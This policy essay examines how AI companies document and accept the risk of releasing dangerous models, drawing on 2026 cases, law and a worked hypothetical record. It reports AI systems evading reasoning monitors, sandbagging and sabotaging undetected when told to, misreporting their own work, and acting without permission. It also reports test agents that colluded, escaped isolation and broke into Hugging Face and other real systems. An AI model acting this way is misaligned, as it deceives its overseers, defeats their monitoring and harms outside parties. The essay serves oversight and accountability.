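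### OpenAI's decisions on Astra

OpenAI had to decide what to do about a dangerous model several times in two months. Two of its models had Astra in their names. OpenAI released the first at the start of September and held back its successor late that month.

| Date in 2026 | Decision |
|---|---|
| After the July break-in at Hugging Face | Pauses some training of its latest models for two weeks |
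| 7 August | Cannot rule out that Astra is "Critical" in cybersecurity; pauses internal work with it that does not meet new security controls |
| 28 August | Restarts its largest training run |
| 1 September | Confirms that Astra is Critical and judges its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Releases the model as GPT-6 Astra |
| Week before 28 September | Pauses training of its most advanced models |
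| 28 September | Announces that it is holding back GPT-6.1 Astra |

OpenAI concluded on the evening of 6 August that Astra might be Critical and announced this the next day, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). For cybersecurity, Critical means roughly that a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI applied the stricter controls while it was still unsure, which is how a safety margin is supposed to work. A White House official told Axios that the company had informed the government voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

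Further tests removed most of the doubt. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the answers might have been in its training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it took control of a computer through a well-protected browser.

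The company then listed the safeguards that made release acceptable. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI added filters as a backup to the model's own refusals, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. The US Army's conditional release similarly puts equipment into use with restrictions. For use inside the company, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes encrypted copies of the model, a compulsory test of its behaviour before staff could use it, and an initial period of restricted use.

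OpenAI judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which is the standard in its framework. But it gave no number for the risk that remained or for how much would have been too much. A reader cannot tell whether 91.5% was easily or barely sufficient, or whether 85% would have stopped the release.

### The weakness OpenAI published with the model

OpenAI's release statement, *Safety overview* (2026), comes close to explicitly accepting a risk in one place, where it acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI monitors its models partly by having other AI systems read the reasoning they write before they act. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to mention anything incriminating. When testers told it to perform badly on purpose without getting caught, it succeeded. It could also sometimes carry out sabotage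 tasks without the monitors noticing.

These results come from tests in which people instructed the model to evade the monitors. In other tests, Astra broke security rules less often than Sol. OpenAI therefore had a reasonable argument that a better-behaved model needs less monitoring. But researchers judge a model's behavior partly by watching it, and OpenAI had just reported that Astra is better at hiding things from them.

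So readers know which safeguard had weakened and why OpenAI went ahead anyway, but not how much weaker it could get before OpenAI would withdraw the model. In its statement, OpenAI promised to investigate further but set no limit or date. It also gave no estimate there of what would have been lost by waiting another month. OpenAI had argued in August that models like Astra should help defenders find flaws before attackers do, which could be a strong reason for haste. An estimate of how many flaws defenders would fix in that month would have let others check this reason.

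OpenAI added some important qualifications after it released Astra. One of its tests gave models the chance to attack the computers around the test instead of solving the task. Sol tried to in 56% of cases, and Astra never did. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI added an explanation of how this test related to Astra's training and a warning that the absence of failures does not prove the model reliable in other settings. OpenAI deserves credit for making the correction and listing it in a public change log, but the people deciding whether to release Astra needed the warning more than later readers did.

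It is also unclear who those people were. Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, but none of the company's four posts from 7 August to 3 September mentions the group. They use "we" throughout and list only the company as author. An official who authorizes a US government computer system must personally accept the risk. With Astra, an outsider who thinks the estimate was wrong does not know whom to ask.

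### The model OpenAI held back

GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October and was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without human help. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers found it was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

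OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, publicly explained the decision to stop, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI had announced the earlier decision to release GPT-6 Astra only in the company's name. An acceptance record needs a named person more for a decision to release than for a decision to stop, because a release exposes other people to risk.

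OpenAI held back a finished model weeks before its launch, which is good evidence that safety tests can change its plans. It is weaker evidence of what the company would do under greater pressure, because OpenAI already had a strong model on sale. The company had also just paused training after disclosing that its AI agents had accessed government websites without authorization. It announced the delay the day before AI executives were to meet President Trump, while its chief executive was calling for the industry to slow down.

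Outside researchers welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout but could not check it. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford, quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, wanted a way to find out how the company makes such decisions and thought that those decisions should not depend on a voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, noted that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. The public knew that GPT-6.1 Astra had missed OpenAI's standard, but not what the standard was or how far GPT-6 Astra had exceeded it.

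### Who accepted the risk of the Hugging Face test?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored.

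OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in, which implies that the test ran without them. Companies have a good reason to test this way, because they need to know what a model could do for someone who got past the safeguards. But once testers turn the safeguards off, the test's containment is almost the only protection for everyone else.

In its August and September posts, OpenAI did not name who decided to run a hacking test under those conditions, or mention any estimate of the chance that the agents would get out. It may have an internal record, but it did not mention one. The posts describe what OpenAI changed afterwards, including stronger isolation and a rule that staff should pause an activity if they cannot rule out a serious alarm within 30 minutes.

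Part of the risk was probably accepted and part unnoticed. Turning off the safeguards was a choice, but the route out of the test environment seems to have been a surprise. Having to write "the safeguards are off, so we rely on isolation" on a short form would have given people a reason to ask when someone had last tested the isolation.

Before a US military test with a serious risk, whoever is responsible for the exposed people and equipment must agree to it. But Hugging Face, like the pedestrians in the vehicle example, bore the risk of a test it had no part in. California has since sued OpenAI over the break-in.

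Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems during tests. The company had deliberately turned off the models' hacking safeguards, and an outside firm's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. thezvi notes that models had this unintended access 141,006 times, and that Anthropic noticed only when the events at OpenAI prompted it to review its old tests. In a separate incident, the UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, again without those safeguards, and the model took unauthorised actions online. The people running that test knew the model had internet access and no hacking safeguards, so a named official could have accepted the risk in advance. OpenAI and Anthropic have also acknowledged that their monitoring of AI agents did not cover all of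 the agents' actions.

### Staff who disagree

People inside a company often know about a weakness before its leaders do, as Thiokol's engineers did before the Challenger launch. Anthropic lets staff report suspected breaches of its policy anonymously, gives them a choice of recipients, and promises to protect them from retaliation. Its contracts are not allowed to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. At least 200 employees must have access to the complete Risk Report. Nearly all staff had access until July 2026, when Anthropic reduced the number because the company was growing and some of the information was very sensitive.

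These rules mainly help someone who thinks the company has broken its policy. An employee who thinks a risk rated "low" should have been rated "medium" has no breach to report. Such criticism does go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer before they approve the report, and to the board and the trust afterwards. The objections to the Challenger launch did not get that far. But Anthropic does not have to tell the public about such criticism, and the public learned of the dispute over the August rating only because Anthropic published Claude's review.

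A dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, became public in October 2026. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI dismissed them for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communication with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI maintains that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

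Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing the messages. A company that shares secrets with an outside evaluator needs rules about who may share what. But the three researchers also wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. This could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because employees who are unsure what they may share may decide to tell METR nothing. Outside reviewers would then see less of what staff know, and a favourable review would be less reliable.

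A month later, Axios reported that some staff doubt whether unreleased models can be released safely. The companies haven't yet decided whether to release them, so they still have time to present these doubts, with a written answer to each, to whoever will approve the releases.

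## What must companies write down by law, and can it be used against them?

OpenAI and Anthropic themselves chose most of what they published about their decisions in 2026. Laws in the European Union and California now require some of this paperwork, and a New York law is due to do the same from January 2027. Company lawyers have a reason to limit the detail in it, because anyone harmed by a model could use a signed statement of its dangers in court.

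### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with chemical weapons or the loss of human control over AI. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. It is closer to a risk acceptance procedure than anything US law requires of AI companies.

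A company that signs must define in advance how it will judge whether each risk is acceptable, usually by measurable levels of capability. It must apply these criteria with a safety margin that allows even for the chance that somebody has deactivated a safeguard, as happened with Anthropic's filters on its contractors' chats.

A company that follows the code may develop, release or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable under its own criteria. Otherwise, it has to add safeguards or restrict the model and then assess the risks again. The code has no waiver for urgent cases, whereas a senior enough US military official can sign to accept a high risk.

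However, the company writes those criteria and may update them if it records how and why. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that setting them beforehand prevents a company from adjusting its tolerance just before a release, but the freedom to update them makes this only partly true. The company must have confirmed its framework at least two weeks before a model goes on the market, which does little to stop a company that wants a looser limit.

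Before release, the company also writes a Model Report with its reasons for proceeding. These have to cover why the risk is acceptable, how large the safety margin is, how the company made the decision, and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate the justification. OpenAI's public statement on Astra's weaker monitoring did not include any such conditions.

The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, receives the report unredacted, except where national security laws require redactions. If the office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must still send, without delay, its reasons for proceeding. The public gets a summary at most. The required reasons do not include the harm that waiting would cause, and no named person has to sign for the risk.

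The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among its signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, but Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) notes that it must still comply with the AI Act. The European Commission (2025) promised to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the code.

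The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Developers of older models have until 2027 to comply (SCL, *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025). The office can restrict a model's access to the market or fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

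### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They have to produce four kinds of document:

| Document | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Reviewed every year; changes published with reasons within 30 days | The public |
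| Transparency report, with a summary of the assessment of catastrophic risk | By the release of a new model | The public |
| Summary of catastrophic risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority if lives are in danger |

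A company may redact trade secrets and security details from the public documents, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and keep the full text for five years. Only the attorney general can sue for violations, each of which carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

California does not require the risk to be acceptable, so a company may release a dangerous model if its framework allows this and it publishes the documents. But the company must follow its framework, so breaking a promise that was once voluntary can now lead to a fine. Fortune (2026) reported the first prominent accusation in February, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it had complied.

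This gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks. A broken promise to block 95% of dangerous requests would be easier for the state to prove than a failure to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. But the statute does allow for honest mistakes. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith, so an estimate is not a violation just because it turns out wrong.

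California's rules on reporting incidents leave a large gap. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that OpenAI did not have to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and the other categories are also narrow. The European code, by contrast, gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model.

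New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. The version the legislature first passed would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law instead requires large developers to publish their frameworks and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

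A company can meet much of this with one document. METR (2025) published a framework template that is based mainly on the European code and marks the parts SB 53 requires.

### Waivers for AI that US agencies use

The US government has a waiver procedure for AI, but it applies only to federal agencies' own use of AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees the agencies for the president, set it out in memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. The memorandum defines "high-impact" AI as a system whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must, among other things, test such a system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, and give people a way to appeal.

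An agency's chief AI officer can waive one of these practices for a particular use. The officer must first determine in writing, based on a risk assessment of that system in its setting, that the practice would either increase the overall risk to safety or rights or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The agency must keep a central record of its waivers, reconsider them if conditions change significantly, report them to OMB and publish a summary.

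The first ground calls for the same comparison as the armoured vehicle example. Suppose a hospital system for veterans finds more strokes in time than doctors do alone, and more testing would delay its use by three months. The officer would have to compare the strokes missed during those months with the errors that testing might prevent. The second ground is easier to abuse because an official can call an impediment unacceptable without estimating any harm.

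NASA could not search the shuttle programme's waivers effectively, which shows why the central record matters. Outsiders cannot easily tell how often agencies use the new procedure, because each agency publishes its own summaries and the memorandum does not require OMB to publish a total.

### What the Pinto jury saw

People who argue against written risk acceptances usually cite the Ford Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could leak and catch fire when the car was hit from behind. In 1977, the journalist Mark Dowie published an article about it in *Mother Jones* that featured a Ford cost-benefit memorandum, which put the cost of safer fuel systems at $137 million and the benefit at $49.5 million. The benefit came from preventing 180 deaths at $200,000 each, 180 serious burns at $67,000 each and the loss of 2,100 vehicles at $700 each. In the popular account, Ford calculated that paying for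 Pinto drivers' deaths would be cheaper than spending $11 a car to prevent them.

The law professor Gary Schwartz corrected much of this account in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). Two Ford employees wrote the memorandum in 1973, when the Pinto had been on sale for almost three years. They wrote it for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which was considering a new rule on fuel leaks. It covered 12.5 million cars and light trucks from the whole US industry, and it concerned rollovers, not rear-end collisions. The $200,000 per death came from the regulator's figures, and the memorandum did not estimate what Ford would have to pay in lawsuits.

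Schwartz did not clear Ford, which had turned down inexpensive improvements to the Pinto's tank partly to save money. The sociologists Matthew Lee and David Ermann argued in 1999 that Ford's managers never made a single, deliberate decision to sell a car they knew to be unsafe. In their account, the danger came from ordinary engineering routines, which makes it closer to a tolerated risk than an accepted one.

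In the best-known Pinto trial, *Grimshaw v. Ford*, the judge excluded the famous memorandum from evidence. But the jurors saw other Ford papers, including crash test results and a 1971 review that recommended delaying a protective lining for fuel tanks until 1976. The review put the saving from this delay at $20.9 million. In 1978, the jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a company rather than compensate its victims. The judge cut this to $3.5 million, and an appeal court upheld that sum in 1981, condemning Ford for balancing "human lives and limbs against corporate profits".

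The popular account is therefore wrong about the document, but lawyers are right to worry about papers of this kind. The 1971 review was a written recommendation to delay a safety measure, and it helped the plaintiffs.

A similar analysis hurt General Motors. In 1973, Edward Ivey, an engineer there, estimated that deaths in fuel fires cost the company $2.40 for each of its cars on the road. Lawyers showed his two-page memorandum to a Los Angeles jury in 1999, in a case about six people burned in a Chevrolet Malibu. The jury awarded $4.9 billion, nearly all of it in punitive damages, and the judge reduced the punitive damages to about $1.1 billion.

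### How jurors treat a recorded trade-off

Two notorious verdicts are weak evidence of how juries usually behave, since both cases involved terrible burns and a wealthy company. The economist W. Kip Viscusi tested this more directly in *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000). Nearly 500 people eligible for jury service read about a carmaker that had left a dangerous defect in place. In some versions, the company had compared the cost of a repair with the value of the lives it would save.

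The participants did not reward the company for doing the analysis. They also tended to set higher damages when the company had placed a higher value on a life, perhaps because they used that number as a starting point for the award. A company that took deaths more seriously could expect a larger penalty.

The experiment's participants heard no arguments from lawyers and did not discuss the case with one another, as real jurors would. In every version, the company had decided against the repair, and the tradeoff was between lives and money. An army that fields a vehicle early because it expects to save more lives than it loses has a stronger defense, and Viscusi's result may not apply to it. An AI company could make a similar argument about a model that helps defenders find software flaws, but only if it wrote down an estimate at the time. If the record gives lost sales as the reason for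 haste, jurors will probably compare the company to Ford in the Pinto case.

### The cost of having no record

A company that writes nothing down can still be sued. In a negligence case, a plaintiff usually has to show that the company should have foreseen the danger, not that anyone there wrote it down. Failing to examine an obvious hazard can itself be negligent. Without a record, the company must also rely on its employees' memories to show that it weighed the risk reasonably.

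In 2014, the lawyer Anton Valukas reported on General Motors' investigation of its own failure to recall cars with faulty ignition switches. He wrote that some staff had taken no notes at important safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want any. The missing notes did not protect General Motors, which paid $900 million in 2015 to settle a criminal case over concealing the defect. A compensation fund eventually linked the switches to 124 deaths. The lack of notes probably also made the defect harder for the company's own engineers to find.

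Directors can face a separate claim for failing to oversee safety. In 2019, the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder to sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee, no regular process for discussing food safety, and no sign of such discussions in its minutes. Boeing's directors faced a similar suit over the 737 MAX crashes and settled it for $237.5 million in 2021. These cases matter to OpenAI and Anthropic because both are incorporated in Delaware. A short acceptance record sent to the board would be some evidence that its members were overseeing safety.

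Destroying a record is riskier for a company than never having made one. Once a company expects a lawsuit, it has to keep relevant records. If it deliberately deletes electronic ones, a federal judge can tell the jury to assume they were unfavourable to it.

A company could instead ask its lawyers to commission the assessment and then claim it as confidential legal advice. This protects the request for advice, but the company can still be questioned about the underlying facts. It would also find it hard to use the document as a defence while keeping it secret.

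### Reports that courts or regulators cannot use

Aviation has reduced this conflict for some kinds of information. Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the Federal Aviation Administration. Pilots, controllers and others report errors and near misses, and NASA removes their names before sharing the lessons. NASA took over because pilots were reluctant to report mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. A pilot who reports within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for an unintended violation.

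This protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations. Accepting a risk is deliberate by definition, so the same rule applied to AI would protect the engineer who reported that a filter was off but not the executive who decided to run without it. That seems about right, because people who discover an unnoticed risk need encouragement to report it, while someone who knowingly exposes others to danger should have to explain why.

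Congress has also limited the use of safety analyses in lawsuits, while leaving the evidence of what happened available to victims. People suing for damages cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports, but they can use facts that its investigators collected. Under a 2005 law, hospitals can send analyses of medical errors to special safety organisations without having to hand them over in court, but patients can still obtain their own medical records.

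AI companies have much less protection. A recital in the European code states that reporting a serious incident is "not an admission of wrongdoing", but this would not stop an American court from ordering a company to produce its files. California exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risks from public records requests, but it gives companies no similar protection against a plaintiff who demands the underlying documents.

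### California's suit and the FTC's demands

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, broke its own internal policies, and misled the public about its safeguards. The state brought the case under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

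OpenAI has acknowledged the break-in, so the dispute is about what the company knew beforehand and what it told people. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during tests more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The spokesperson also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the break-in.

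The attorney general now cites some of those publications in the case against OpenAI. Boone notes that they include the company's report that its agents could disable monitoring, and a later paper in which it found that more capable models are harder to supervise. This supports the lawyers' warning that a company's candour can be used against it.

But the state also uses what OpenAI did not disclose against it. It complains that the company answered subpoenas with public material and a few dozen redacted messages, and argues that the full extent of the danger is therefore unknown. The state also cites nearly a decade of OpenAI's public warnings about AI-powered hacking to show that the attack was foreseeable. OpenAI would have gained little by leaving the risk of the July test off a form, because it had already warned publicly about that kind of risk.

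If such a form exists, investigators will probably ask for it. On 4 August, state attorneys general sent OpenAI the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), which covers all materials "relating in any way" to its advanced hacking tests, earlier intrusions and internal policies. A form showing that someone had checked the test's isolation would help OpenAI, but one showing that an executive had read a warning and signed without reducing the risk would be very damaging.

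California is asking for $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If the court counted only the 80 incidents, the total would be $400,000, but the court could also count every misleading statement or misled customer. The state's other demands, for orders to change OpenAI's practices and for any profits from the alleged violations, may matter more to the company.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive and unfair business practices, is also investigating. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) confirmed the inquiry in October, and *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) described the requests. On 26 October, the commission also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). A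 subpoena is a request for evidence and does not mean that the FTC has found a violation.

In a negligence suit, a candid record can prove that the company knew of the danger. In a deception case, the record helps the company if its public statements match it, because a customer who was told about a weakness can hardly claim to have been misled about it. The company is in the worst position if its internal assessment is frank but its public one is reassuring.

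### May companies agree to wait?

If only one company delays a risky model, it may lose customers. Competitors could solve that problem by agreeing to wait, but the agreement might be illegal. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of the plaintiffs' subscriptions.

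Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, describes the alleged agreement as mostly public. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate on slowing down. OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis responded favourably the same day. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several labs asked the government to support a global slowdown of automated AI development.

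The plaintiffs will have to show that these statements amounted to an agreement. Executives can publicly support the same idea without promising one another anything, and they are generally free to lobby for a law. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, or to a company slowing down on its own, as OpenAI did in the summer.

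If there was an agreement, safety may be a poor defence. In 1978, the US Supreme Court struck down an engineers' society's rule that stopped its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court replied that antitrust law does not let competitors decide for themselves that competition is harmful. Standards for testing a model have a better chance in court than a shared schedule for releasing one, because they restrict competition less.

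Amodei anticipated the problem in his essay and asked the government to mediate talks between the companies, or at least enable them. Until it does, a company that delays a model has good reason to record its own test results as the grounds for the delay, because a note that its rivals had also promised to wait could be used against it in a lawsuit.

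## What should a risk acceptance record for an AI model contain?

A company may have to defend a risk acceptance to a court or regulator years after somebody signed it. The record should therefore be short enough for the signatory to read properly and complete enough for an outsider to check. No existing procedure covers everything it needs, but a record for an AI model can borrow fields from several. For example, the US military's urgent purchasing rules require an analysis of the harm from waiting, which NIST's authorization to operate leaves out. NIST requires an expiry date, which the military's system safety standard does not.

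### The record for an invented release

A hypothetical company has trained a model that is good at finding flaws in software. Hospitals and small firms could use it to repair their computer systems, but criminals could use it to break into those systems. The company's safety framework requires a filter that stops 99.5% of requests for help with break-ins, but the filter stops only 98% in tests. Engineers need 60 days to improve it, and the company wants to release the model now.

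The company expects 10,000 of these requests a month. A filter that met the requirement would let 50 through, while the present one lets 200 through. Over 60 days, the model would therefore answer about 300 more harmful requests than the company's own rules allow. With other invented details added, the record could look like this:

| Field | Borrowed from | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement unmet | Waivers at NASA | The filter must stop 99.5% of requests for help with break-ins; it stops 98% |
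| Added risk | The US military's system safety standard | About 300 extra harmful answers (range 160 to 520), leading to perhaps 3 break-ins |
| Cost of waiting | Urgent military purchasing | 8 break-ins that users of the model would have prevented |
| Alternatives rejected | NASA | Waiting; a stricter filter setting, which would refuse most legitimate repair work; release to vetted organisations only, which would prevent 3 of the 8 break-ins |
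| People exposed | The military's user representatives | Anyone whose computers criminals may attack; most are not customers |
| Compensating measures | British nuclear regulation | Suspension of any account after three blocked requests |
| Signatory | NIST and NASA | The chief executive, by name, with the written agreement of the head of safety |
| Dissent | NASA | Two engineers think the test requests are out of date; the company will add new ones every week |
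| Conditions | Emergency use authorizations | The model runs only on the company's own servers, and no other product may use it |
| Expiry | Authorizations to operate | Day 60; public access then ends unless the new filter works or the board approves a renewal |
| Trigger for withdrawal | Emergency use authorizations and the European code | The filter stops less than 97% in a weekly test, harmful requests exceed 15,000 a month, or somebody publishes a trick that defeats the filter |
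| What the public sees | Emergency use authorizations | The whole record on the day of release, except the wording of requests that get through |

Many companies could not fill in the first row this precisely. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve published frameworks and notes that xAI and Magic, a smaller developer, rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most of the others. A company that has promised only to "sufficiently minimize" a risk should choose a number before it sees the test results. Otherwise, it can then decide that 98% is sufficient, and there is no unmet requirement to record.

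Companies also need a rule about which decisions require a record. NASA's rule covers decisions that nobody calls a risk acceptance, such as cancelling a promised test or moving a project to its next stage with known risks. Under a similar rule, Anthropic would have needed a record when it replaced the full tests of Model 2 with a shorter review.

### Where the 300 comes from, and what it omits

Suppose the company tested its filter on 1,000 harmful requests and 20 got through. The true share could easily be anywhere from 1.3% to 3.1%, which means between 160 and 520 extra harmful answers over 60 days. This range accounts only for the chance that a different 1,000 requests would have given a different result. The true number could be much higher if real attackers write cleverer requests than the testers did, which is what the two dissenting engineers are worried about.

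The extra answers also won't all lead to break-ins, since some of the people asking will be curious students and some will get advice that doesn't work. The company assumed that 1 in 100 would, which gives the 3 break-ins. This rate is the least well-supported number in the record, and the decision depends on it. If the rate is 1 in 50, the early release causes 6 break-ins and prevents 8, so it is still better than waiting, by 2. But releasing the model only to vetted organisations would prevent 3 and cause hardly any, which would make it the better choice.

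The record therefore needs to include the rejected alternatives. A company can make almost any release look urgent by comparing it only with doing nothing for 60 days. The release looks good compared with waiting, because it prevents 8 break-ins and causes 3, but it prevents only 5 more than a vetted release would and still causes 3. NASA requires managers to document the serious alternatives to an important decision, with a summary of the risks and the pros and cons of each.

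The figures also omit persistence. If each attempt is independent, someone who keeps rephrasing a request has an even chance of getting an answer after about 35 attempts at 98%, compared with about 139 at 99.5%. Suspending accounts makes this harder, but a determined attacker can open new ones. The figures don't measure severity either, since the 3 break-ins could lock three laptops or force three hospitals to turn ambulances away. The record covers only one danger, so it does not show whether the model's total risk is acceptable.

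### Who signs and what ends the release early

The chief executive should sign the record, because whoever signs is weighing the company's launch against harm to outsiders, and a product manager does not have authority over both. The head of safety also has to agree. At NASA, the independent technical authority created after the Columbia accident has to agree that the technical case is sound, that the manager has the authority to accept the risk, and that the risk is acceptable. If it disagrees, it must send the decision one level up. If it agrees, the manager still has to report the acceptance to the next level, where someone can track the total risk accepted.

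In the invented company, if the head of safety refuses to agree, the decision moves up to the board, and the record includes the objection in the head of safety's own words.

The first two triggers are set to stop the release if about 300 harmful requests a month get through instead of 200. The company cannot count these requests directly, because a filter that recognised them would have stopped them. Instead, staff can send new test requests through every route into the model each week, and have a slower, more thorough program search past conversations. Testing every route would also reveal a filter that somebody had switched off, as happened with Anthropic's contractors.

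A trigger is only useful if somebody can act on it quickly, so the record should name the person who can end public access at night or at a weekend without first asking the chief executive.

### NASA's rule on consent

The record described so far resembles one for a military vehicle. But unlike the soldiers who drive that vehicle, who are represented by their command, the hospitals in the hypothetical release have no one to represent them.

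When an activity puts people such as astronauts or pilots at risk, NASA requires formal consent from their official spokesperson and from their supervisors. An older policy (NASA, 2008) required the risk takers themselves to volunteer and a supervisor to agree. It explained that the supervisor served as a check because someone might be reluctant to decline an inappropriate risk.

That policy and its July 2022 replacement also cover employees and the public. NASA (2022) requires the consent of an authorised official who represents whoever might be harmed, unless following accepted standards already establishes that consent. Employees may refuse any work that would expose them to a risk of death or serious injury they consider unacceptable. The Administrator, who heads the agency, consents on behalf of the general public or delegates that power to another senior official.

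This is weak consent, because people living near a launch site do not choose the Administrator, who also wants the agency's missions to go ahead. But the Administrator is a public official who answers to the president. An AI company's chief executive has no comparable standing to consent on behalf of a hospital that has never bought the company's products.

Telling users about the risk, as doctors must do with an emergency vaccine, would help only the users. A company could get closer to NASA's rule by showing the draft record to people who represent those at risk, such as a hospital association, and publishing their objections. These representatives could not stop the release, but the company would have to answer them in public. Real consent would require an official with the power to refuse or standards the public had a say in.

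### Other places where the analogy fails

The military refers the decision on a large risk to an official who is further from the programme's schedule. In a company, the person at the top usually gains most from an early launch. The head of safety works for that person and may depend on them for a budget and a job. The board can overrule both, but its members normally answer to shareholders. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to solve this problem, although its approval of a Risk Report is required only when marginal risk is a major reason for proceeding. At a minimum, the pay of anyone who signs the record should not depend on the release date.

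Estimates are also worse for AI than for machinery. Mechanics can count worn brake pads, and the invented company can at least count requests. Ziosi and colleagues point out that there are no relevant historical data on losing control of an AI system. They also note that some risks may come from many interacting scenarios, which makes them hard to express as a single figure. For a risk like this, the most useful entry may be a list of the safeguards the company depends on, the evidence for each, and what staff would see if one began to fail.

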